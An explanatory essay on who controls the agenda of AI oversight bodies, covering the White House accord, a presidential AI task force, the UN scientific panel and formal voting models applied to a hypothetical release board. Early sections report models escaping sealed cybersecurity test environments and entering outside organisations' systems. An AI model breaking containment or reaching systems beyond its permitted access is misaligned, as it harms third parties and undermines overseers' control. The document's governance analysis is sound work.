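# Who sets the agenda in multi-party oversight bodies for AI evaluations, incident reviews and release decisions

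## The bodies that oversee advanced AI and what they decide

Oversight bodies for advanced AI are boards, committees, panels and agencies that review AI systems, or incidents involving them, and decide or advise on what should happen next. Some sit inside developers, the companies that build the systems. Others belong to governments, groups of companies or outside experts. A body is multi-party when its members or other participants have different interests. A developer wants to bring its model to market, a government may want to use the model or keep it from a rival state, an outside evaluator wants enough access to test it properly, and members of the public are affected by the result.

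### Three kinds of decision

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a cybersecurity evaluation, for example, testers put a model into a sealed-off computer environment and see whether it can break into the machines there. Somebody has to decide which models are tested, which dangers the tests cover, who runs them and how hard the testers try.

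An incident review is an inquiry into harm, or a near miss, involving an AI system. In *US AI accord*, Kumari describes two recently disclosed sets of incidents that would call for one. OpenAI reported that models in cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environments, gained internet access and entered external systems. Anthropic later reported several cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during testing. Reviewers of such cases try to establish what the model did, why the barriers failed and what the developer should change.

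A release decision settles whether, to whom and under what conditions a developer makes a model available. A company can open a model to everyone, offer it only to vetted customers, switch off some abilities, or wait. The US government now has a part in this stage. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The order gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before public release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*; an earlier proposal had 90 days. This gives officials a month to test a model and raise objections, but access alone does not let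 them block its release. Outsiders could not check how the process worked, and in September a group of policy advocates was still asking Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The same body, or a chain of bodies, often handles all three kinds of decision because the decisions draw on the same facts. The escapes at OpenAI began as evaluations and became incidents, and anyone deciding whether to release those models would want to know about both. Evaluation results are usually the main evidence for a release decision. When something goes wrong after release, investigators ask what the evaluations missed, and their answer may lead the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, which is a new release decision. Three separate bodies would each have only part of the evidence. A chain also has a weakness, because at each step the person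 who writes the report for the next body chooses what goes into it.

### Who sits on the bodies, and what they can do

Safety committees of company boards have the most direct control over a model. Their members are directors of the developer, and because a board can give orders to management, such a committee can have real power inside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can delay a release. When one company builds a model and another sells it or puts it into products, the two may share an oversight body. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board before the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

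Companies use industry standards bodies to agree on common practices, not to make decisions about particular models. These practices bind a company only to the extent that it adopts them. A Standards Authority for Frontier AI is at the planning stage.

Government testing institutes employ technical staff who examine models, mostly with the developers' cooperation. In the United States, this is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It is formally independent, but the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Statutory expert panels are set up by law and draw their members from outside industry and government. The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent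 experts, who can alert the EU's AI Office to a dangerous model but cannot give a developer orders.

| Type of body | Example | Do its decisions bind? | Who supplies its information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee of a company board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, inside the company | The company's managers and staff |
| Body shared by two companies | Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | Only as far as the two companies have agreed | Staff of both companies |
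| Industry standards body | Regular meetings of the White House accord's signatories | No; each company chooses whether to adopt the result | The member companies |
| Government testing institute | CAISSI | No; other officials decide what to do with its findings | Developers, through access to their models, and the institute's own tests |
| Statutory expert panel | The EU's scientific panel of independent experts | No; it advises and sends alerts | The AI Office, the developers and the experts' own research |

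Bodies with more power over releases tend to be less independent of the developer. The people whose votes can stop a release sit inside the developer or in a body it helped create, while outsiders mostly advise. Governments have stronger powers over companies, but these belong to ministries, regulators and courts rather than the institutes that run the tests. In every row of the table, much of the information comes from the developer.

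### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document of 29 September 2026, is a recent American attempt to join several of these bodies into one system. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Six executives signed it with Trump: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg); Elon Musk, whose company xAI now belongs to SpaceX; and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, others attended the White House meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whose companies also develop AI models.

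The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control, which CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, and the law firm Crowell & Moring both set out in some detail:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The areas of concern include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
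2. An internal team, which checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work and gets faults fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The auditor judges whether a company's monitoring works as designed, not whether a particular model is safe enough to sell. In the published accounts, no one in the four layers is expressly assigned that second judgment. The committee comes closest, since Kumari describes it as responsible for making sure that the company fixes the problems the reports identify.

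Much therefore depends on what the committee is told. The accord identifies who reports to the committee, but neither CNA, Kumari nor the legal reading in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions any rule about who decides which findings go into those reports, how serious a problem must be before the directors learn of it, or whether the directors may order a test themselves. These omissions are unsurprising in a one-page text, and each company can presumably settle these points as it likes. Each company also has discretion over its auditor, since Kumari notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

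On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Letting an internal team report directly to the board might help in a case like that, but only if the team could do so without approval from the executives who had dismissed the warnings. The reported terms do not make clear whether it could.

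The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but no court can enforce it. Its text leaves room for later legislation ("over time, it may make sense to codify these steps"). The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads the accord as formal self-regulation, which seems right because each of the four layers is either inside the company or works under an arrangement the company makes.

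Crowell & Moring point to a precedent for this approach in the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden brokered with a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Since then, several states have passed laws on transparency plans and the reporting of critical incidents. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. State law may therefore require a developer to do some of what it has voluntarily promised the White House. The firm also sees a legal risk in the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards together, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

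### Who watches over the accord

At the signing, Trump also suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He gave no names and did not explain how the committee would work.

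The committee of ten seems never to have been set up in that form. Instead, on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four officials: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump presented the Force as a follow-up to the accord, but he had announced plans for an AI task force before the companies signed anything, so it may not be the committee he had in mind on 29 September. The Force also did not start out as the accord's enforcer. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published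 material that gave it that role.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, adopted a charter and began a 120-day term, which runs to the middle of February 2027. Its members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses), and model control and accountability. Job losses and harm to children, both familiar public worries about AI, are not listed as separate areas. The Force may still take them up, because Trump also told it to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

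By December the Force was in practice handling the follow-up to the accord, though it had no power to compel the companies. On 3 December its members met representatives of the six companies and set a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same date each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet and review the company's compliance with the accord.

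The wording is firmer for the auditor, whom the companies "agreed" to hire, than for the committee that will read the auditor's reports. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the Force's chairs and the company leaders agreed on the dates together. This gave the companies under review a say over the committees' work, since they helped decide when the review would start. That may be the only way to run a voluntary scheme, because a company that dislikes a deadline can ignore it.

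If the companies keep to their aim, directors will meet by the end of January to review a set of reports. They may order repairs, ask for more tests or press for a delay to a release. But they cannot act on a finding that somebody further down the chain left out, or on a model that nobody sent for review. A panel of scientists in Brussels or a joint board of two companies has the same limit, because it can vote only on what reaches it. The decisions of all these bodies therefore depend on who chooses what reaches them, and in what form.

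## What it means to control an agenda

An agenda is the set of matters a body has to deal with and the form and order in which it considers them. In *Modeling Agenda Power*, a study of the United States Congress, Cox and McCubbins (2005) define agenda power as the ability to influence "what gets voted on, when, and how". For an oversight body, it helps to divide this ability further, because a rule may give an evaluator one kind of control and leave the others with a developer.

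An invented release board with nine members illustrates the differences. It decides whether, and on what conditions, developers may release new models. Three members come from developers, two are government officials, two are outside evaluators and two represent the public. One of the nine chairs the meetings. Each member has one vote, and a motion needs five to pass. Even the developers, the largest group, need two more votes, and the other six members can outvote them if at least five agree.

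### Six agenda powers

| Power | What its holder can do | Example on the release board |
|---|---|---|
| To list a matter | Put a matter before the body, so that the body must deal with it | An evaluator makes the board consider a model's escape from its test environment |
| To keep a matter off | Prevent a matter from reaching the body | The chair rules that test environments are outside the board's remit |
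| To word the question and the options | Fix what members vote on and which answers they can give | Members may choose between release now and release in 30 days, but cannot choose no release |
| To fix order and timing | Decide when the body takes up a matter, and after which others | The chair schedules the discussion for the week after the release |
| To set the default | Determine what happens if the body takes no decision | The developer may release the model after 30 days unless the board objects |
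| To write the rules of procedure | Decide who holds the other five powers, and within what limits | The board's founders let only the chair list matters |

Each of these powers can change the result even if the members and their opinions stay the same. They also limit one another. If an evaluator can list a matter without anyone else's consent, nobody has the right to keep it off. A chair who alone can list matters can also keep any matter off by not listing it.

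When members vote, they choose among answers to a question that somebody has already set. Nine members can have equal votes even though one of them controls the agenda, and a secretary who draws up the agenda may have no vote.

A veto overrides a board's decision after the vote, while control of the agenda can prevent the vote from happening. Suppose six members vote to delay a model's release and a minister overrules them. The developer releases the model, as it might have done if the chair had never listed the question. But after a veto everyone knows what the board wanted and who stopped it, whereas a chair who keeps a question off the agenda may leave no trace in the minutes.

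A party has a right to list an item if the board must take it up even when the chair ignores the party's request. Otherwise the request is only advice, though either may begin with a letter asking the board to look at a model. Influence can also get items listed. An evaluator whom the chair respects may get every item she asks for, but she could lose that advantage as soon as someone else takes the chair, whereas a right to list comes from a rule and doesn't depend on the chair's goodwill.

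### Keeping issues from being decided

Political scientists of the early 1960s often studied power by looking at who got their way when a community made a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. "Decisions and Nondecisions" (1963), also by Bachrach and Baratz, described "nondecision-making" as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

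In a nondecision, a grievance never becomes an issue that the release board has to decide. If the board discusses a model and chooses to take no action, it has made a decision.

One objection to studying nondecisions is that researchers can't observe something that didn't happen. Any board fails to discuss thousands of topics, most of them because nobody cares. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but replied that researchers can observe the process behind it. They can find a latent issue, meaning a grievance that people have but do not press, and they can find what holds it back. Bachrach and Baratz called this obstacle the "mobilization of bias", political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase for the values and rules of the game that favour some issues over others.

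Their example came from a study of a small town that its authors called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it decided everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals.

The reply works for Springdale because researchers found people with a grievance and could work out why they had not pressed it. It works less well for a concern that nobody has put into words. On a release board, the evidence of a suppressed safety concern would be refused requests, early agenda drafts and the recollections of staff who decided not to raise it. Without any of these, an outsider can't tell whether a concern was suppressed or never existed.

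A high success rate also doesn't prove that someone has power over the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz point to what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, every bill may pass, but that doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, if the chair always grants an evaluator's requests, the evaluator may have learned not to make requests the chair would refuse.

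The six agenda powers therefore cover only the formal part of nondecision-making. The informal part also needs different remedies. A guaranteed right to list items would solve the problem of a chair striking out an evaluator's item, but an evaluator who doesn't submit an item because she expects the developers to retaliate may not use that right.

### Positive and negative agenda power

Cox and McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda*, separate positive agenda rights, which let their holder propose a measure or speed it up, from negative ones, which let the holder delay or block it. On the release board, the right to list is positive and the right to keep off is negative. Control over timing can be either, depending on whether the chair uses it to bring a matter forward or to put it off. (Cox and McCubbins call blocking rights "veto" rights as well, although their holders often use them before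 any vote.)

Cox and McCubbins illustrate negative agenda control, the power to block bills, with a simplified House of Representatives. Some existing policies lie to the left of what the middle member wants, and others to the right. Suppose a Democratic majority can block every bill that would move policy to the right. Every bill that reaches a vote then moves policy to the left, and most Democrats gladly support it. The party has changed the overall direction of policy without pressing any member to vote against their own opinion. Cox and McCubbins say the example overstates their theory, since even Democrats would like to move some policies to the right.

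Similarly, if the chair of the release board blocked every proposal for stricter release conditions and let through every proposal for looser ones, any change the board made would loosen them. Each vote could be fair, and someone reading the minutes would think the board had freely chosen to relax its rules.

This kind of control is less secure when members can easily overturn it. In the House, members can in principle appeal when a bill is blocked, but Cox and McCubbins assume that doing so usually takes more effort than it is worth. On a nine-member board, five members could overrule the chair in a few minutes if the rules allowed it and they knew what the chair had blocked. The chair of a small board may therefore need secrecy, or a rule against appeals, to have the same control.

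Cox and McCubbins also describe a trade-off within a governing coalition between the right to block proposals and the right to make them. Partners who want different things prefer strong blocking rights because each fears what the others might propose, while partners who agree are more willing to let each other propose. If this carries over to oversight bodies, a board of developers, officials, evaluators and public members will tend to have many ways to stop a matter and few ways to force one through. The comparison is imperfect because politicians in one party need each other to win elections, and members of a release board don't depend on each other in this way.

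The right to keep a matter off the agenda helps those who prefer the default, meaning what happens if the board does not act. If a developer may release its model unless the board objects, keeping the matter off the agenda helps the developer. If a release needs the board's approval, the same right lets an opponent delay it indefinitely. The default also affects how much the person who words a proposal can gain when members may accept or reject it but not amend it. Political scientists analyse such votes with the setter model.

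### When a matter is really on the agenda

Suppose an evaluator submits an agenda item about a model that repeatedly breaks out of test environments, and the chair puts it last of eight. The meeting ends after the sixth item. The next meeting is a month away, and the developer releases the model in two weeks. The item was on the printed agenda, but the chair effectively kept it off because the board had no chance to act on it before the release. This is true even if the chair meant no harm and the meeting overran.

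A useful definition therefore needs a time limit. A matter is on the agenda if the rules oblige the body to consider it while a decision can still make a difference. The rules can do this by setting the body a deadline or by imposing a standstill, which delays the release until the body has dealt with the matter. A minority listing right, which lets fewer than half the members put a matter on the agenda, is worth little without a guarantee of this kind.

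A narrow question causes a different problem, because it can leave out a majority's objection. Suppose the board may ask whether a safeguard is adequate but not whether the model should be released. All nine members may agree that a filter works well against requests for help with biological weapons, while six of them also think the developer should hold the model back because it hacks other computers. The board votes nine to nil that the filter is adequate, and the developer can truthfully announce a unanimous vote, even though the board never voted on the release. The auditors in the White House accord have a similarly narrow task, since they check only a company's controls.

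If the chair chose the wording that sets such a limit, the members could press for a broader question at the next meeting, but if the wording is in the board's charter, they need the agreement of whoever can amend it.

The chair may also list the right question in good time, but the developer may withhold the test data. The question is still on the agenda, because the board can discuss it and vote on it. The developer controls information, which is not one of the six agenda powers. But under some defaults, withholding data can be as effective as a right to keep the question off the agenda. If the board needs evidence of danger to stop a release, the developer gains by withholding that evidence, whereas if the developer needs the board's approval, withholding data only delays its own product. The board therefore needs a right to demand the data, or a default under which missing data counts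 against release, rather than another right to list.

### Who writes the rules: the UN's scientific panel

The United Nations left the rules of procedure open when it founded its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lets them elect two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs and set up working groups "as needed". The resolution contains no rules on who may propose a topic, who may block one or how members settle a disagreement.

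The Assembly set part of the agenda itself. It limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so military uses stay off the agenda even if the experts consider them important. It also asked for reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments what the evidence shows but not what to do about it.

The Assembly was more specific about who sets the agenda of another body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. Under the same resolution, which created the Dialogue, two co-chairs appointed by the President of the General Assembly choose its main topics. In October 2026 the President chose the permanent representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs for the next session, in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the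 Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Negotiators also had more detailed plans for the panel. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, quote a March 2025 draft under which a committee of experts would have defined the research areas, set up the working groups and appointed their chairs. Morse and colleagues wanted the resolution to fix four working groups and to have a council of forty member states approve the annual report. Any state on the council could have added a dissenting footnote to the experts' text, but changing the text would have taken a two-thirds majority.

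Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel's administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. A plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure at the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, but Oweke argues that the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write the rules and administer them.

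In practice, the full panel seems to have made many of the choices. At its first meeting, in March 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that they would establish their own working methods and set priorities (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). In June, co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, told the General Assembly that the whole panel had chosen seven working groups, on themes from AI science to human rights (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). By his account, members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Volunteer facilitators kept the groups on schedule but had no extra say. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent editorial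 decisions, and any member could attend.

This arrangement is open, but it still distributes power over the agenda. The seven themes determined which subjects had a team to write about them, and the editorial group had some control over timing. Most members already had two or three meetings a week, so those with more free time could probably make more use of the open arrangement. Because the panel sought consensus, dissenting members also had some power to keep a finding out. Bengio's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people who must agree move toward the centre. In the published version, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that it had full discretion over the content and that no member is expected to endorse every point.

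Some outsiders found this insufficient. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, write that it is unclear whether the panel sets its own agenda. They also ask why the report gives more prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel chooses the topics of its shorter thematic briefs, its secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review its findings. Bengio's account explains who chose the seven themes. These sources answer only part of the criticism, because neither explains how the panel ranked its findings or what it does when members cannot agree.

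Another international report on AI has clearer rules. The *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, which the British government published, gives the chair the final say on who joins the writing group and sets out a procedure for disputes. The chair has more power than anyone seems to have on the UN panel, but outsiders can see who has it. The UN panel can still revise its methods before its first full annual report in 2027. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult experts and others from outside. If it does, it will have to decide whether they may propose topics or only comment on those the panel has chosen.

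## How much control of the agenda changes the outcome

A proposal needs five votes to pass on the nine-member release board, but whoever writes it can often get a result that most members would change if the rules let them. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out the size of this advantage in the simplest case, a single take-it-or-leave-it vote. They were writing about local budgets, where the proposer, or "agenda setter", might be a school superintendent who wants to spend as much as possible and puts one budget to the voters. If the voters reject it, the law determines what the schools get, which may be last year's sum or nothing.

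### One proposal and one vote

Suppose the board has to decide how strict the conditions for a model's release should be, on a scale from 0 (immediate release without conditions) to 10 (no release). The members' ideal levels are 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and the three lowest belong to the developers. Each member votes for whichever plan is closer to their ideal. The median member, who has four colleagues on either side, has an ideal of 6.

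The setter model then takes four steps:

1. Members compare the proposal with the default and with nothing else. They may all prefer some third plan, but they can't vote for it.
2. Members whose ideals are closer to the proposal than to the default vote yes. The dividing line lies halfway between the two.
3. The proposal passes if the median member accepts it and fails if she does not, because everyone on one side of her votes the same way as she does. She accepts a proposal x if |x − 6| ≤ |default − 6|, in other words if x is at least as close to 6 as the default is.
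4. Among the plans that the median member would accept, the proposer picks the one closest to his own ideal.

If the default is 8, for example, the median member, whose ideal is 6, accepts anything from 4 to 8. A developer whose ideal is 3 therefore proposes 4 and wins with the votes of the members at 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6. The median member is indifferent between 4 and 8, but Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. They call this assumption unimportant because a proposer could win over such a voter with a tiny concession.

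The table shows the strictness the board ends up with under each of four defaults. In the last column, the chair prefers a strictness of 3 and can keep the matter off the agenda, but if she lists it, members can amend the proposal freely.

| Default | Only a developer with ideal 3 may propose | Only a member with ideal 9 may propose | Anyone may amend | Chair with ideal 3 may keep the matter off |
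|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 (no release) | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Free amendment leads to 6, the median member's ideal, because she and everybody on one side of her form a majority for it against any other plan. A sole proposer moves the result from 6 toward his own ideal by the distance from 6 to that ideal or to the default, whichever is smaller. He gains nothing if the default is 6. The further the default lies from 6, in either direction, the more he can gain, until he reaches his ideal.

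A strict default doesn't protect the majority unless the majority can also write or amend the proposal. Under a default of 10, nothing is released without the board's approval. But if a developer writes the only proposal, the board approves a strictness of 3, because the members at 5 and 6 vote for it when their only other choice is no release. With the looser default of 5, the same developer can't get approval for anything it prefers, so the result stays at 5, which six of the nine members prefer to 3.

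It does protect them against a chair who wants a loose result and can only keep matters off the agenda. She knows that a listed matter will end at 6, so she lists it only if she prefers 6 to the default. She therefore leaves any default from 0 to 6 in place, but has a reason to call the vote if the default is 8 or 10.

Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern in public spending. Voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them than if every cent needs their approval. If schools get nothing unless voters approve a budget, the superintendent can use that prospect to win a much larger budget than most voters want. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a proposal, then before the US Congress, to review federal programmes from zero at least every five years. Supporters hoped this would cut waste, but if few members would really abolish a programme, the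 agency that writes the programme's budget can demand more when the alternative is zero.

If a permit for an AI model expires unless the board renews it, members may accept a lax renewal to avoid switching off a model that hospitals and banks depend on, particularly if the developer drafts the terms. The developer would have less leverage if expiry led to moderately strict conditions rather than a ban.

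The median member does not always decide the vote. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a town that votes on how much to spend on replacing an old bridge. The voters' opinions of the old bridge can't be predicted from how much they would like to spend on the new one. As the old bridge gets better, the largest sum that will pass falls, and the deciding voter changes several times. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a sum that they all think is too large.

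On the release board, the default might be a three-month postponement, which most members regard as about as good as a strictness of 8. One of the two members at 7 needs the model sooner and would accept any plan with a strictness of at least 3. With her vote, the developer can pass a plan at 3 instead of 4 and no longer needs the median member's vote. A proposer needs to know which plans each member would accept over the default, and then find the five members whose votes require the smallest concessions.

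### Several issues and a series of votes

Release plans also differ in who gets access, how long testing lasts and which abilities the developer switches off. When plans differ in several ways, usually no plan beats all the others the way 6 does on the single scale.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chain of majority votes can lead from any plan to any other if plans vary in at least two dimensions, members judge them by distance from their ideals, and every plan loses to some rival. A chair who alone decides which plans members compare, and in what order, can therefore lead them to any plan she likes. The theorem applies only if members vote on each pair without considering later votes, and the chain may be long. With two dimensions, every plan loses to some rival for almost any arrangement of ideals.

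*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters. In the board's case, each voter stands for a bloc of three members who want the same thing. The blocs choose among four plans, W, X, Y and Z, with Z as the default. A non-voting chair likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z.

| Members | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
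| Bloc A | Z | W | X | Y |
| Bloc B | X | Y | Z | W |
| Bloc C | Y | Z | W | X |

The chair first proposes Y instead of Z, and blocs B and C vote for it. She then proposes X instead of Y, which passes with votes from blocs A and B, and finally W instead of X, which passes with votes from A and C. Each vote is six to three. The board ends with W, although all nine members prefer Z, the plan they started from, to W.

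Members with any experience would anticipate this. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that foresight limits a chair who has to fix the list of proposals in advance. She can't reach a plan that the default "covers", meaning that a majority prefers the default to that plan and every plan that beats the default also beats that plan. Z covers W because only Y beats Z, and Y also beats W. The best she can get is X, by announcing X for the first vote and Y for the second. Blocs A and B accept X because they know that otherwise Y will defeat Z.

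Ali and colleagues studied what happens when the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. She gets W again, even though everyone looks ahead. In the last of three rounds, the chair will propose whichever plan she likes best among those that can beat the default, so Z would become Y, Y would become X, and X would become W. Members know this in the second round, so if the default is still Z, the board will end with X, and if it is Y, the board will end with W. The first vote, officially between Y and Z, is therefore a choice between W and X. Blocs A and C prefer W, so they vote yes, and for the same reason they support the chair's next two proposals.

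All nine members would be better off if they rejected every proposal and kept Z. But in the last round blocs B and C would have to reject Y, which they prefer to Z, and nobody can hold them to a promise to do so. A binding agreement among the members would defeat the chair. The model excludes such agreements, though a small board that meets every month might reach one informally.

The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A choice is manipulable if, for every plan other than the chair's favourite, there is another plan that both she and a majority prefer. The chair then gets her favourite from any default, given enough rounds. On the single strictness scale, the condition fails unless she agrees with the median member. If her ideal is 3 and the default is 5, the outcome is 5 however many rounds there are, because a majority rejects every plan she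 prefers to 5. In two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the chair's ideal lies outside the area that the members' ideals span. In three or more dimensions, it almost always holds, even if the members nearly agree and the chair wants something quite different.

A chair can therefore gain by combining questions. If the board is deciding only on strictness, she may add the length of testing and the list of customers, even where the existing arrangements already suit her. It helps her more if she can also offer benefits that members value separately, such as research access for the evaluators. Under majority rule, three rounds are then enough, and requiring a larger majority doesn't stop her unless it gives somebody a veto. In the model, being able to hand out the benefits is enough, even if she never does.

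A rule limiting each proposal to one question would limit this kind of bundling, but it could also make the questions too narrow to express a majority's real objection. Fixing the order of votes in advance is a less reliable protection. In the example, it stops the chair from getting W and leaves her with X, but with slightly different preferences it helps her, because it lets her commit to a later proposal that she would otherwise drop. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) adds that earlier theorists had considered only one type of agenda, in which each proposal faces the winner of the previous vote. Ordinary parliamentary practice also allows other types, which give the agenda setter more influence even over members who vote strategically.

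### Committees in the field and in the laboratory

The models assume that the proposer knows what everyone wants and that members vote mechanically for the better of two results. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe a chance they had to try something similar on real people. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but the members still disagreed strongly and were to settle the matter by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

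With so many options, a club can't compare every fleet with every other, so it has to eliminate them in groups. If members first vote on the number of aircraft, every fleet of any other size drops out, including one that might have won a direct comparison. If they first vote on the type of aircraft, different fleets drop out. Plott and Levine concluded that in some circumstances controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision, but they did not know how wide that range was.

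The club could not repeat its meeting under a different agenda, but laboratory committees can. Levine and Plott's first experiments left little doubt that the order in which a committee eliminates options can largely determine what it chooses. However, the participants could hardly talk to one another, unlike members of most committees, and this might have made them easier to steer. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore designed a new experiment that encouraged discussion. The agenda was still the predominant factor in the committees' choices, although several theories and some earlier results had suggested that discussion would weaken its effect. This is good evidence that more discussion is not enough to counter the agenda's influence, although a laboratory group has no staff, press or next meeting. Cohen and colleagues also caution that nobody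 had replicated the applications to complicated situations in the field.

Proposers did less well in an experiment closer to the setter model. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested the economist William Niskanen's theory that a government bureau can impose its favourite plan on a passive legislature, as long as the legislature prefers it to the default. In their experiments, a participant with sole power to make proposals could bargain with the voters but not impose a favourite plan. Proposers have also consistently taken less than theory allows in experiments where several people divide a sum of money by vote.

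One likely reason is that, in the model itself, the proposer's best offer often leaves the decisive voter with almost nothing to gain from accepting. With a default of 8, the median member of the release board doesn't care whether she gets 4 or 8, so annoyance at the developer may be enough to make her refuse. With a default of 10, accepting 3 brings her only one point closer to her ideal. If she insists on a plan within two points of 6, and the developer believes her, he has to offer 4. This is better for her, but still two points looser than the board would choose for itself. Romer and Rosenthal leave out such bargaining because their voters act separately and vote once.

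Taking turns or adding proposers is not a dependable remedy for agenda control. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, ran committee games with three voters and competing proposers, and the results suggest that just duplicating the bureau is not enough. In the setter model, two developers with ideals of 2 and 3 would give the board little choice if both preferred to keep the conditions loose. An outside evaluator with an ideal of 9 has a reason to compete with them for the median member's vote.

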